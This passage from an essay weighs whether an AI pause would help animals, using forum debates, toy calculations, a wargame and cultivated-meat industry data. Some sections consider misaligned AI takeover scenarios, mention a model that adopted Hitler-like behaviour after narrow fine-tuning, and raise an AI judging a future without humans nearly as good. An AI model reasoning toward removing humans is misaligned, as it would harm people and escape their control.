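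A commenter on *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni's summary of his argument, said that anyone who isn't certain of being clueless should still do what looked best before, but with less confidence. This works for someone who already has a view, so Dickens could keep supporting a pause, and someone who expected AI to free animals could keep opposing one.

### Whether it also undercuts the case against a pause

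A consistent sceptic about the long run should doubt the harm from delay (q·C·T) as well as the benefits (G). The harm would come sooner, which might seem to favour opponents of a pause, and DiGiovanni thinks that when a project's benefits arrive later than its harms, it's especially plausible that the harms are greater. But all anyone knows is that farms would keep running during a pause. Those years of farming are extra only if transformative AI would otherwise have closed the farms, and that is also a forecast about a transformed world.

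Vaintrob and West might make an exception here because they expect some technology to outcompete farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen. If that is a concrete reason, someone applying their rule would count the harm from delay and might ignore the long-run benefit, which would make a pause look bad for animals. Dickens could reply that he has a concrete reason too, since extinction rules out every good future for animals. People applying the rule could therefore disagree about a pause, depending on which reasons they accept as concrete.

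If a sceptic treats G and the harm from delay as zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, and any other work that helps animals is better than campaigning. A range of estimates gives a less definite answer. If a pause would be worth between −10 and +20 years' worth of present suffering, and a campaign raises its chance by one in a thousand, the campaign is worth between −0.01 and +0.02 years' worth. The shrimp project from the first section is worth 0.01, so the campaign might do twice as much good as that project, or as much harm as the project does good.

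### Waiting as a way to keep options open

Supporters of a pause can argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to wait, because people can resume development after a pause but may never be able to undo the damage if AI goes badly.

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to help or harm animals, and by equal amounts, so going ahead is worth nothing on average. During a pause, researchers learn to predict the outcome with 60 per cent accuracy, and people go ahead only if the prediction is good. The average gain is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1 times the size of the possible benefit or harm. Waiting loses nothing in this example, because q is zero when AI is as likely to harm animals as to help them.

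But people may go ahead with AI anyway, because it is good for them. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that they would give it up for the sake of animals, the gain from a pause falls to 0.005 times the stake. If the stake is 1,000 years of suffering at the present level, the gain is still five years. A campaign that raises the chance of a pause by one in a thousand would then be worth 0.005 years, half as much as the shrimp project.

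Keeping options open can be a concrete reason for a pause, provided that waiting doesn't remove other options or do much harm itself. A permanent ban wouldn't qualify. Later decision-makers must also know more and be willing to act on that knowledge. A contributor to the discussion of Mogensen's paper asked why people who are clueless now would be less clueless in the future, and why giving them more power would be good if they might use it badly. This is a serious problem for animals, because the people who kept the option would also decide how to use it. DiGiovanni also doubts that there is much of a case for calling this strategy robustly good.

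### What an advocate could do without an answer

One response, which philosophers call bracketing, is to set aside the effects one is clueless about and act on the rest. DiGiovanni thinks that someone deciding whether to fund electrical stunning for fish can ignore its unknowable effects on digital minds in the far future, but still has to consider whether the stunning often fails and causes more pain. Bracketing would leave very little of the case for a pause, because nearly everything a pause might do for animals would happen after AI has transformed the world.

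Buhler points out that the result of bracketing can depend on whom one leaves out. Preventing an AI takeover looks bad if an advocate considers only farmed animals, but good if the advocate considers only people.

Near-term work can have the same problem. DiGiovanni imagines a reform that reduces chickens' suffering by 5 to 30 per cent but also makes chicken more expensive, so people eat more fish and shrimps. He supposes this adds suffering equal to 0.5 to 25 per cent of the chickens' original total. The net effect could range from a reduction of 29.5 per cent of that total to an increase of 20 per cent. He therefore prefers projects that work quickly and simply, and that people can measure and stop if they go wrong. Paying farmers to use more humane pesticides might qualify, but a pause probably wouldn't, because nobody could observe its main effects on animals until long after it ended.

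An advocate could also diversify by funding both the pause campaign and the shrimp project. In the earlier example, the combination would achieve between 0 and 0.03 years' worth of good, so it would do no net harm. But if the campaign could do twice as much harm as assumed, the shrimp project would no longer make up for it. Buhler makes the same objection to pairing AI safety with animal work, arguing that advocates need to know how large the possible harm is to get the balance right.

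That leaves investigation, which Vaintrob and West favour and Vinding's approach also supports. Jo_ is less hopeful, because researchers in this field can rarely check whether they're right. Jo_ also considered a fund that would save money until it became clearer how AI was developing, but thought its managers would struggle to know when to spend it. The most useful question to investigate may be whether animals would fare better under human control than after an AI takeover, since even a modest answer would narrow the range for *a*.

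Buhler accepts that reducing the risk to humanity may be worthwhile even if its effect on animals is unknown. But if he's right that nobody can tell whether a pause would help animals, people who want one for human reasons can't count animals as a further reason.

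## Whether a future that goes well for people goes well for animals

Most supporters of a pause want to protect people. Even if a pause would do that, its value to animals depends on how animals would fare in futures where people survive. Buhler thinks nobody can say how they would fare. Others in the same March 2026 debate gave probabilities, and the two most useful to compare are about 30 per cent and about 70 per cent.

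### What the vote measured

The EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), held from 23 to 29 March, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." The first version in *Help me refine the Forum's Choice debate topic* referred to "other sentient beings", which would have covered digital minds. A later version said AGI would "probably" go well for animals, and defined "probably" as 70 per cent. The final statement dropped that word, but Dickens and at least one other participant answered as if it were still there.

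Anyone logged in to the forum could vote by dragging an icon along a slider on the front page, and could attach a comment. The slider had no labels for the first few hours, so early voters had to guess which end meant agreement. The forum published the final result as a picture, which Steven Rouk, a participant in Tremlett's discussion thread, described as showing a slight majority on the "disagree" side, with clusters around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree".

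The vote is weak evidence about what will happen to animals. The voters were forum users who chose to take part, and few of them have special knowledge of how societies change after a new technology arrives. Tremlett chose not to define "AGI" or "goes well", so people answered different questions. The same position on the slider could also mean different things. Buhler voted 0 per cent because he thinks nobody should rely on the statement, while another participant put his disagreement at 90 to 95 per cent because he expects an AGI aligned with people to keep exploiting animals. One voter moved the icon slightly towards agreement to avoid being a pessimist.

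In the comments, the most common reason for disagreeing was that industrialisation made people richer but also produced factory farming. Erich Grunewald accepted this but thought the pattern could end. In his view, people's values towards animals have improved, but cheap meat production has so far outweighed that improvement. He expects technology to eventually make it cheaper to act on those better values.

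### Why one estimate is 30 per cent and the other 70

Simon Eckerström Liedholm is a biologist who works on strategy at Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the welfare of wild animals. He gave a probability of about 30 per cent that a future that goes well for people also goes well for animals. By his standards, people only have to end up at least as well off as they are now, while animals' good experiences must outweigh their bad ones and the balance must be meaningfully better than it is today. Many mediocre futures therefore count as good for people and bad for animals, which lowers his estimate.

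He started from 50 per cent, as someone with no information might, and then found mostly reasons for pessimism. He thinks AGI is most likely to go well for people if developers align it with something close to the values of an average person today. Those values permit factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If AI locked them in, the moral circle would stop widening. He cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added animals to Claude's constitution. In *AI Alignment*, Singer, Fai and Ziesche similarly complain that alignment proposals largely disregard animals, and argue that people should prevent harm to animals where this takes little sacrifice.

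Eckerström Liedholm thinks AGI could plausibly make animal farming obsolete, so he is pessimistic mostly about wild animals. He spent only a few days on his essay and says he is very uncertain. Good evidence that moral circles would keep widening after AGI would change his mind.

Aidan Kankyoku, the advocate who wants animal groups to join a "make AI go well" movement, wrote in Tremlett's thread that a future that goes well for people has a 70 per cent chance of going well for animals. He doesn't calculate the number, and he cares more about the remaining 30 per cent, which he considers far too high to leave animals to ordinary alignment work. But he says that alignment researchers hope to build AI that keeps growing morally instead of holding one fixed set of values, and that every AI safety advocate he has met cares deeply about animal suffering. If such people succeed, their AI might treat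 animals much better than the average person does now.

The biggest difference between the two is probably over lock-in. Suppose, for illustration, that animals have an 80 per cent chance of a good future if values can still change after AGI, and a 10 per cent chance if AI locks in today's values, since cheap substitutes for meat or some other accident might still help them. If L is the chance of lock-in, the chance that things go well for animals is

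0.1 × L + 0.8 × (1 − L)

This comes to 30 per cent if L is 71 per cent, and to 70 per cent if L is 14 per cent. Neither writer gives these inputs, but they show that two people could differ as much as these writers do while disagreeing only about lock-in.

Some of the gap also comes from definitions. Alistair Stewart, who gives priority to preventing suffering, sets a much higher standard than Eckerström Liedholm for saying that AGI has gone well for people. He expects that in any world that meets it, people would have kept and developed their moral wisdom, and so would have abolished animal exploitation and dealt with suffering in the wild. Under that standard, it is nearly true by definition that a future that goes well for people goes well for animals. But Stewart also thinks such worlds are a very small fraction of possible futures, so his optimism gives advocates little evidence about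 the worlds a pause is likely to produce.

Peter Wildeford pointed out another ambiguity that matters a great deal for a pause. The statement could be about evidence, meaning that if someone learned only that AGI had gone well for people, they should expect that animals did well too. He thinks that is fairly likely, because such a world would probably be rich, technologically advanced and moving away from factory farming. Or the statement could be about causes, meaning that the things that make AGI go well for people also make it go well for animals. He is less hopeful about that, because developers may simply train AGI to imitate the values of the 2020s.

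An advocate deciding whether to campaign for a pause needs to know whether making AGI go well for people would also make it go well for animals. The two outcomes might tend to occur together because wise and careful societies are more likely to achieve both. A pause that only gave engineers time to fix a technical fault wouldn't make anybody wiser, so animals might do worse after it than the correlation alone would suggest.

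Dickens's estimate shows how much this can matter. He also arrives at 70 per cent, in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, by taking an average over the worlds in which he expects alignment to succeed:

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.70

The 0.30 is his probability that humanity decides not to build superintelligence or that it takes a long time to arrive, and the 0.15 is his probability that alignment turns out to be easy. So two thirds of the futures his 70 per cent covers already include a pause or a long natural delay. If superintelligence arrives soon and still goes well for people, his estimate for animals is only 50 per cent. His 70 per cent therefore doesn't show that animals will be fine without a pause.

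### A wargame in Warsaw

Sentient Futures, a group concerned with how AI will affect all sentient beings, ran a wargame on the question in September 2025. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement spent three hours in Warsaw playing governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and animal advocates. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing AI-run farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

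The game went badly for animals. The player representing the US government banned cultivated meat in the first round, and governments put food security ahead of animal welfare whenever war or high prices threatened. The players agreed to pause AI progress, but the agreement soon collapsed. By the last round, the United States and China were close to war.

The game can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. The organisers adapted the game from an exercise about an AI race, wrote the starting scenario themselves and called their forecasting amateur. One participant noted that an earlier run had also ended in conflict between the United States and China, but the similarity may only reflect the game's origins. The game also ended with the world on the edge of a world war, which isn't a future in which AI has gone well for people, so it provides almost no evidence about the statement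 in the debate. It is mainly useful for identifying possible weaknesses in advocates' plans, such as relying on public pressure that takes years to build.

### If people lose control

The debate statement covers only futures that go well for people, but a pause is mainly meant to prevent futures that don't. To judge a pause, an animal advocate has to compare how animals would fare under human control with how they would fare after an AI takeover. A misaligned AI that took over might leave most of nature alone, or might destroy it, for example by clearing land for power stations and computers.

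| Outcome | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People keep control | Farms close, change or expand, depending on what people want and what the alternatives cost | People help them, leave them alone or take them to other planets |
| Misaligned AI takes control and animals survive | Farming probably ends, because people no longer have the power to continue it | Hunger, disease and predation continue, probably with nobody trying to help |
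| Misaligned AI destroys most life | Nearly all die | Nearly all die, and few or none come after them |

The distinction between the two kinds of takeover also matters in *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*. Someone who believes that life on Earth contains more suffering than happiness, and always will, might think the end of all life would be an improvement. But if humans died out and wild animals survived, they would go on suffering without the only species that might one day have helped them. The same person could therefore consider one takeover better than human control and the other worse.

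Buhler's argument that human survival keeps farms open applies only if the alternative is an AI takeover. But people might keep control with or without a pause, and the pause might change only how they treat animals.

Nobody knows which kind of takeover is more likely. A commenter on *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* expects AI systems to keep both humans and other animals or to keep neither, because humans and cats are more like each other than like an AI. If that's right, most futures without people are also futures without animals, but this is a guess about the motives of AI systems that don't exist yet. Animal suffering might also continue even if every animal died, since Dickens raised the possibility that a malevolent superintelligence would fill the universe with animal-like beings that do nothing but suffer.

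### Whether human survival is good for sentient beings

Dickens thinks preventing human extinction is good for sentient beings because people who survive with an aligned superintelligence could use it to end factory farming and reduce suffering in the wild. They could also create far more happiness than exists now. In a comment on his essay, he describes a standard argument that an ethical superintelligence would leave Earth to humans and use the rest of the universe to create as much wellbeing as possible. On this argument, leaving Earth to humans would take up a tiny share of all available resources, so even a slight chance that doing so matters morally would be reason enough.

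The commenter he was answering doubted this, because humans and animals are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce wellbeing. A superintelligence devoted to the good of all sentient beings might replace them with something more efficient. So a future that is good for sentient beings in general could contain few animals or none. Advocates who care about how much suffering and happiness there is could accept that outcome, but those who want animals to go on living would not.

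The main moral objection to Dickens comes from suffering-focused ethics, a family of views on which preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, matters more than creating happiness. The philosopher Roger Crisp gave a general version of it in the New Statesman (2021). He imagines someone who could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise end all life on Earth. Deflecting it would clearly be right if extinction were bad for everyone, but the future will also contain beings in unbearable pain, and on some views no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for that. Crisp thinks extinction might be good, but he doesn't claim that it would be, a caveat Cook (2025) quotes. He thinks people should study the question much more carefully.

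Other philosophers value human survival for reasons that don't require adding up happiness and pain. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a view that humanity is valuable in itself and that people should conserve it as they would other valuable things that already exist. Someone who holds this view has a reason to want a pause whatever happens to animals, but that reason doesn't make a pause any better for animals.

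Even a strongly suffering-focused view doesn't imply that an AI takeover would be good. Unlike an asteroid that destroyed all life, a misaligned AI would remain afterwards, with great power and unknown aims. It might keep animals, simulate them or create new kinds of suffering minds. Someone who prioritizes preventing the worst outcomes could therefore support a pause because a takeover might lead to them. They would also care strongly about how people later used their power, since human control wouldn't guarantee avoiding those outcomes either.

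### Wild animals on other planets

In a future that goes well for people, the largest danger to animals may be the spread of wild ecosystems beyond Earth. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, a 2026 essay for people convinced that AI will transform the world, describes factory farming in the far future as unlikely and nature as the greater concern. People might want to create nature reserves and rainforests throughout the universe, and the easiest way would be to copy those on Earth, including their hunger and predation. The essay suggests that people could instead design beautiful ecosystems without suffering, perhaps by making the animals peaceful herbivores or unable to feel. But that would take deliberate effort, and few people think about wild animals' welfare at all.

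Jo_ argued in Tremlett's thread that people will have less practical need for biodiversity after AGI, so fewer of them will want to spread it. Tristan Katz thought people would have good reasons to take ecosystems with them to other planets, such as maintaining a breathable atmosphere. Kankyoku could imagine people taking factory farms instead of nature. Someone replied that nobody capable of living on Mars would keep a thousand cows there to make cheese.

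Eckerström Liedholm points out an asymmetry that makes even a small risk important from a suffering-focused view. The number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, which limits how much suffering people could prevent here, but there is no similar limit on how much they could add by seeding other planets or simulating animals in very large numbers.

Even small probabilities can dominate the comparison. One participant, Jo_, put the risk of wildlife being spread to other planets at about 0.1 per cent under a misaligned AGI and 1 per cent under a human-friendly one, so human control adds about 0.9 percentage points. Suppose that life in the wild is bad on balance, that each new planet would contain as much suffering as Earth does, and that people who kept control would be certain to end all the suffering in nature on Earth. The extra risk would outweigh that benefit if people seeded more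 than 111 planets (1 divided by 0.009). If they had only a 10 per cent chance of ending the suffering on Earth, 12 planets would be enough.

Our galaxy has billions of planets, so if wild animals have bad lives, the comparison depends almost entirely on who would be more likely to fill those planets with animals. Jo_ tentatively thinks people would. If wild animals' lives are good on balance, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. Eckerström Liedholm is very uncertain which is true, but thinks it somewhat more likely that their lives are bad overall.

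The argument that people help wild animals by accidentally reducing their numbers also assumes that the animals' lives are bad. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* argues that a lasting civilisation would keep wild populations permanently lower, unless it spreads wild animals to space.

### Whether animals will matter much at all

The "AI-pilled" essay also makes a more basic objection to animal-specific work, which is that other animals won't play a very important role in the future by default. It argues that the worst futures would be ones in which someone deliberately tortures huge numbers of humans. These would be worse than a universe of rainforests, because suffering in nature is only incidental. The best futures, in its view, would contain huge numbers of happy humans. According to the essay, a future with flourishing humans, no animal suffering and almost none of today's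 kinds of animals would be at least 90 per cent as good as one in which those animals flourished too.

Other writers expect digital minds to outnumber humans and animals. Dickens argues in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* that either AI progress slows or superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds among the new inhabitants. Eckerström Liedholm accepts that almost all experiences after AGI could belong to simulated minds that are neither human nor animal. If so, the fate of animals would be weak evidence of whether the future had gone well for sentient beings.

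The essay's 90 per cent figure comes from comparing two futures without animal suffering, so it concerns only how much happiness would be missing if animals were gone. It doesn't show that a future full of suffering animals would be nearly as good as one without them. An advocate could accept the figure and still think it extremely important to prevent a future with so much suffering.

A commenter applied the same reasoning to people. An AI might consider a future with happy AIs and almost no humans 90 per cent as good as one that kept humans, especially if removing humans made disaster less likely. People who would object to that reasoning from an AI should be cautious about applying it to animals. This doesn't prove that animals will matter as much as humans, but it's a good reason not to dismiss them in advance.

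The essay itself gives two reasons why work on animals might still be worthwhile. First, few people do it, and progress may be easy. Second, training AI to be indifferent to animals may be dangerous. A language model trained on 90 harmless statements matching Hitler's biography began to behave like him, so training an AI to hold one bad value could lead it to adopt others. Customers annoyed by pro-animal AI might push companies to train indifference into their models. People would also lose a great deal if the result were an AI that simply followed popular opinion in 2026.

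The essay expresses more confidence in the AI safety community, describing it as thoughtful about animals and well ahead of animal advocates in thinking about the far future. One commenter disagreed, having hardly ever seen AI safety people publicly consider what alignment means for animals. The commenter had often seen them dismiss the problem in public by saying that some humans care about animals, so an aligned AI will too. The commenter thought that argument was probably correct but much too thin for stakes this high.

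### How each answer changes the value of a pause

Suppose a pause would make a takeover less likely. To estimate what this is worth to animals, score a good future for them as +1, an equally bad one as −1, and a future with no animals as 0. If human control has a 30 per cent chance of being good for animals and a 70 per cent chance of being bad, its average value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If those chances are reversed, it is +0.4. The table shows how much better or worse human control is than each kind of takeover.

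| Chance that human control is good for animals | Compared with a takeover that leaves no animals | Compared with a takeover that leaves animals in a bad future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| 70% | +0.4 | +1.4 |

The two estimates lead to opposite conclusions only if an AI takeover would destroy animals. If it would leave them alive and suffering, preventing it helps them on either estimate, because people might treat them better. An advocate who shares Eckerström Liedholm's pessimism therefore needs a view on what misaligned AI would do to animals before rejecting a pause.

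The table probably undervalues human control in the 30 per cent row. Eckerström Liedholm counts a future as bad for animals even if their lives stay much as they are now, so many of the futures he counts as failures may be less bad than −1. If the average failure were 0.4 times as bad as a success is good, human control would be worth 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02, slightly more than a future with no animals. A suffering-focused advocate would adjust the value downward instead, because they would give the bad futures more weight.

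A pause might also change how people treat animals once they have secured control. Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of keeping control without a pause and a 70 per cent chance with one, and that a takeover would leave no animals. If human control has a 30 per cent chance of being good for animals, a pause that changes nothing else lowers the average outcome for animals from −0.24 to −0.28. The pause breaks even if it also raises that chance to about 33 per cent. If the chance is 70 per cent without a pause, the pause helps animals even if it lowers the chance to 68 per cent.

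A pessimist could therefore support a pause for the sake of a fairly small improvement in how people treat animals. Eckerström Liedholm doesn't propose a pause, but he guesses that the sooner AGI arrives, the worse it will be for animals, because people would have less time to think about how to protect them. If he's right, delay helps animals in the futures that go well for people.

These figures leave out other planets. If people are much more likely than misaligned AI to spread suffering wild animals through the galaxy, the bad futures under human control would contain far more suffering. A pause would then harm animals on average even at 70 per cent, unless it also made people less likely to spread wild animals. An advocate who believes this would want any pause to come with serious work on wild animal welfare, or with limits on taking ecosystems into space.

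Advocates who care only about animals can ignore the digital-minds objection and use the table as it stands. But those who care about all sentient beings, and expect most of them to be digital, would judge a pause mainly by whether it led people to create happy digital minds instead of miserable ones. The choice between 30 and 70 per cent would hardly matter to them.

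## Whether advanced AI would end animal farming or intensify it

If AI gave people a better way to make meat, they could stop farming animals without caring more about them. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?* gives a reason to expect this. Suffering takes a complex brain, and it would be very surprising if the best possible chair or bowl needed one, and almost as surprising if the best way to make meat did. Wild animals need brains to find food and escape predators, but meat doesn't have to do either, and a brain uses energy. Once producers knew how to grow good meat without a brain, they would probably leave it out.

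The brain is only a small part of what producers would save by growing meat without the animal. A chicken's brain weighs a few grams, and far more of the bird's feed goes into bones, feathers, organs and body heat. But blood also carries oxygen to the muscles and removes waste, and the immune system fights infection. A company that grows meat from cells has to do all of this with pumps, filters and sterile steel tanks, so the argument about brains doesn't show that cultivated meat will ever be cheaper than chicken. The long-run trend probably still favours cultivated meat, because the animals will always limit how efficient a farm can become, as Lewis Bollard pointed out in an older piece for Open Philanthropy.

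Farming might survive for other reasons. Some people may want traditional meat out of nostalgia, though they would probably prefer animals on open pasture to animals in sheds. Farmers might also use genetic engineering to breed animals that suffer less. Governments sometimes make food rules that benefit nobody. The "AI-pilled" essay gives the example of bans on Golden Rice, a variety engineered to supply vitamin A, and describes a scenario in which someone bans all major changes to food just before such decisions become permanent.

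People who follow AI closely tend to accept the argument that it will end animal farming. A commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* noticed that effective altruists who don't work on animal welfare are about as certain of this as Matt Reardon, a defender of the argument who is 99 per cent sure, while most of those who do work on animal welfare think the risk that farming continues is unacceptably high. The commenter suspected that animal advocates are biased towards thinking their work still matters, but also that they know better how often people choose meat from mistreated animals over the alternatives. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, since someone could be 95 per cent sure that farming will end and still find the remaining 5 per cent risk unacceptable.

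### The hurdles for cultivated meat

In March 2026 Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities listed what would have to happen before AGI could replace farmed animals with cultivated meat. Somebody would have to direct the AI at the problem, which isn't certain if a few governments or companies control it and would rather use it on cancer or national security. Then the product would have to get past scientists, factories, regulators, politicians and shoppers, roughly in that order. McKay gave these example probabilities:

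| Hurdle | Example probability of clearing it |
| --- | --- |
| AGI solves the remaining science | 95% |
| Manufacturers scale up affordably | 85% |
| Regulators speed up meaningfully | 50% |
| Political opposition eases | 40% |
| Consumers accept the product | 70% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70, or about 11 per cent. McKay uses this figure to show that a result can be unlikely even if it depends on several likely steps, not as a forecast.

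The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, and McKay accepts that they aren't. Success at one step might make the others easier, because a cheap and popular product is harder to ban. If the five steps were as strongly correlated as possible, the combined chance would be 40 per cent, the lowest of the five individual figures. But success could also lead meat producers to lobby harder against a product that threatens them, and the combined chance could then be well below 11 per cent.

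One commenter objected that cultivated meat will get more than one attempt, because countries will pass and repeal bans until the rules settle. If the chance of clearing every hurdle is 11 per cent in each five-year period, the total chance over fifty years is 69 per cent. McKay's figures are therefore compatible with being fairly confident that animal farming will end eventually, unless AI or a treaty locks in the rules before then.

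Another objection is that politics as people know it won't survive. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens criticises work that analyses the short period before superintelligence, and uses McKay's discussion of bans as an example. A commenter on McKay's essay argued that even AI as capable as a top human expert would put nearly everyone out of work if it were cheap to copy, and that it makes little sense to predict how farm lobbyists would behave in such a world. McKay replied that institutions and tastes might change slowly, for example because people insist that humans make the final decisions. She limits her analysis to AGI and says most of it won't hold if superintelligence soon follows.

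*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) takes a middle position. It estimates a more than 20 per cent chance that transformative AI will produce a technical roadmap for cultivated meat (the "clean meat" of the title) within 15 years. The roadmap wouldn't end factory farming by itself, but it might make campaigns against factory farming two to ten times as cost-effective. That would give advocates a reason to save money now. If the chance is 20 per cent, a dollar kept until then would do 1.2 to 2.8 times as much good on average as a dollar spent today, ignoring the risk that money no longer matters by then. The essay also suggests removing some obstacles early, for example by ensuring that producers can get cultivated meat certified as halal.

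Plant-based meat could help cultivated meat replace animal farming. It is already closer in price to ordinary meat than cultivated meat is, and AI might help companies make a version that people prefer. Shops sold $6.6 billion worth of plant-based meat and seafood in 2025, about 8 per cent more than the year before, according to Frozen Food Europe's *Alternative Protein Sector Shows Signs of Recovery Despite Uneven Consumer Demand*. That is still a tiny fraction of what people spend on meat.

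### Where cultivated meat stands in late 2026

Cultivated meat companies have cut costs, but outsiders can't easily check by how much. The growth medium, the liquid that feeds the cells, makes up roughly 55 to 95 per cent of operating costs, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat*, which covers evidence up to April 2026. A widely cited 2021 analysis estimated that the meat would cost $37 per kilogram to produce, even if the world made 100,000 tonnes a year. Since then, an analysis funded by the company Believer Meats has put the medium at $0.63 a litre, and another company, Clever Carnivore, claims $0.07.

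How much the medium adds to the cost of meat depends on how many litres a kilogram requires. Clever Carnivore's medium adds $0.70 per kilogram if it takes 10 litres and $3.50 if it takes 50. *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports that the consultancy Arthur D. Little thinks cultivated meat is getting close to the price of ordinary meat. But the industry still produces very little. In April 2026 the French company Parima and its Australian partner Vow made just over two tonnes of finished product, about as much meat as a thousand chickens provide.

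Equipment is also getting cheaper. Meatly, a British company, tested a 320-litre tank that cost £12,500, whereas such tanks can cost £250,000. But Rethink Priorities cites an estimate that making 0.3 per cent of the world's meat in 2030 would take 11 to 44 times the tank capacity of the whole pharmaceutical industry. Even if AI made the cells ten times as productive, replacing half of the world's meat would take roughly 180 to 730 times the pharmaceutical industry's capacity. Unless AI also made construction much faster, the switch would take decades.

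Annual investment in cultivated meat fell from between $1 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, depending on the estimate, to about $75 million in 2025. Believer Meats built a plant that could produce 12,000 tonnes a year, but it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, allegedly still owing $34 million for the construction. The Dutch company Meatable has also closed, according to Food Ingredients First's *A very good time to invest* (2026). Some of the remaining companies now share equipment and sell to pet food makers to earn money while they wait for approval to sell their meat for human consumption.

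Regulators have been slow to approve cultivated meat. Singapore took four years to approve a thin-cut steak from the Israeli company Aleph Farms, which expects to start production there in the first half of 2027 (Food Ingredients First, *Aleph Farms clears Singapore regulatory hurdle as cultivated beef nears commercial launch*). In October 2026 the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand approved Parima's duck cells, although ministers could still ask for a review (Food Ingredients First, *Gourmey cultivated duck clears key Australia-New Zealand regulatory hurdle*). No cultivated meat is on sale as human food in the EU. The European Food Safety Authority may publish its first opinion on cultivated meat in early 2027.

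It is hard to predict whether shoppers would buy cultivated meat because so few have had the chance. *What do consumers think of cultivated meat?* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) reports that about half of consumers in one survey said they would try it. But surveys like this can mislead. In a study of ordinary meals, people chose the meat-free option 59 per cent of the time when the choice was hypothetical, but such meals made up only 36 per cent of real sales. Taste may be less of a problem than people's beliefs about the food. People who were served an ordinary burger and told it was cultivated rated it higher than the burger they believed was conventional. Yet *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* argues that people strongly prefer food they see as natural, and that AI could strengthen this preference as easily as weaken it.

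Official forecasters expect people to farm more animals. In 2025 the OECD and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) projected that by 2034 people would eat 21 per cent more poultry, 13 per cent more beef and 5 per cent more pork. If chickens stay the same size, about 15 billion more of them would be killed each year. The FAO also expected production of fish and other aquatic animals to grow by about 10 per cent between 2022 and 2032, mostly on farms. These projections assume that policy and technology continue much as they are now, so they show roughly the trend that AI would have to change.

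### What AI has contributed so far

Companies use AI mainly to save on experiments. A company may have a thousand possible recipes for its growth medium and enough money to test a hundred. A machine-learning model can pick the most informative hundred, learn from the results and suggest what to test next. Multus, which makes growth media, has built such a system. Hoxton Farms uses a model to count cells from images, so workers don't have to stain them with dye. Gourmey, now part of Parima, helped build a digital twin of bird cells, a computer model on which it can test changes before paying for a real experiment.

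Rethink Priorities found little evidence that tools like these are behind the fall in costs. The figures come from the companies, and nobody has published a measurement of how much cheaper AI has made cultivated meat. It also found no published case of a cultivated meat company using AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies might be hiding what they do, but the more basic problem is a shortage of data to train models on, because experiments with cells are expensive and companies keep the results secret.

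The report's judgments about the next five years, which assume that transformative AI doesn't arrive in that time, include these:

| Problem | Is AI helping now? | Could it help within five years? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cells and growth medium | Partly | Yes |
| Taste and texture | No | Yes |
| Cost of plants and equipment | No | Unclear, probably not |
| Regulatory approval | Partly | Partly |
| Political bans | No | Probably not |
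| Consumer acceptance | No | Unclear |

AI helps most with problems companies were already making progress on. The report's best guess is that AI might cut six to twelve months from a two-and-a-half-year regulatory process if it halved both the time companies spend preparing applications and the time officials spend reviewing them. Many applications take longer. The European Food Safety Authority took just over five years to give an opinion on Solein, a protein powder made by microbes, according to Food Ingredients First's *Solar Foods’ Solein gains positive EFSA opinion as Fazer prepares EU launch* (2026).

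Meat producers can use AI too, and they have more data and money than cultivated meat companies. Rethink Priorities suspects that AI will still help cultivated meat more, because the field has more unsolved problems that AI is good at solving. Ordinary farms have fewer easy gains left, although AI could help fish farmers a great deal, or make it possible to farm species that nobody can farm profitably today.

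### How farms use sensors and AI

Precision livestock farming starts with a sensor, such as a microphone in a chicken shed. Software cuts the recording into short pieces and measures features like pitch and loudness. A model trained on recordings that people have labelled then estimates whether each piece contains a distress call or a cough. If these sounds are more frequent than normal for birds of that age, the system alerts the farmer or adjusts the ventilation automatically. Cameras that track how pigs move and tags that record how much a cow eats work in much the same way.

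Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept from a system that detects illness in farm animals. If 10 pigs in a herd of 1,000 are ill, a system that detects 90 per cent of ill pigs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones will flag 9 ill pigs and about 50 healthy ones, so roughly five alerts in six are wrong. A farmer might check every flagged pig if pigs are valuable and labour is cheap, but no one will do that for a chicken worth a few dollars. Systems in chicken sheds therefore mostly monitor the whole flock. They can catch a disease early or fix bad air, but they do little for an individual bird with a broken leg.

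There is less evidence that these products work than their marketers imply. In a 2021 review, Stygar and colleagues found that independent researchers had validated only about 14 per cent of the sensor products then on sale for monitoring dairy cows. Even a sensor that measures a cow's movements accurately may not improve her life, because that depends on how the farmer uses the information.

Even so, the largest producers have adopted the technology. Muyuan, China's largest pork producer, built a complex designed to produce about 2.1 million pigs a year, and Reuters reported in 2020 that its equipment included automatic feeders and infrared cameras to detect pigs with fever. At that scale, workers can't inspect each animal closely every day. Cameras may detect sick pigs that workers would have missed, but they also make it practical to keep so many pigs in one place.

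### Better lives or more crowded sheds

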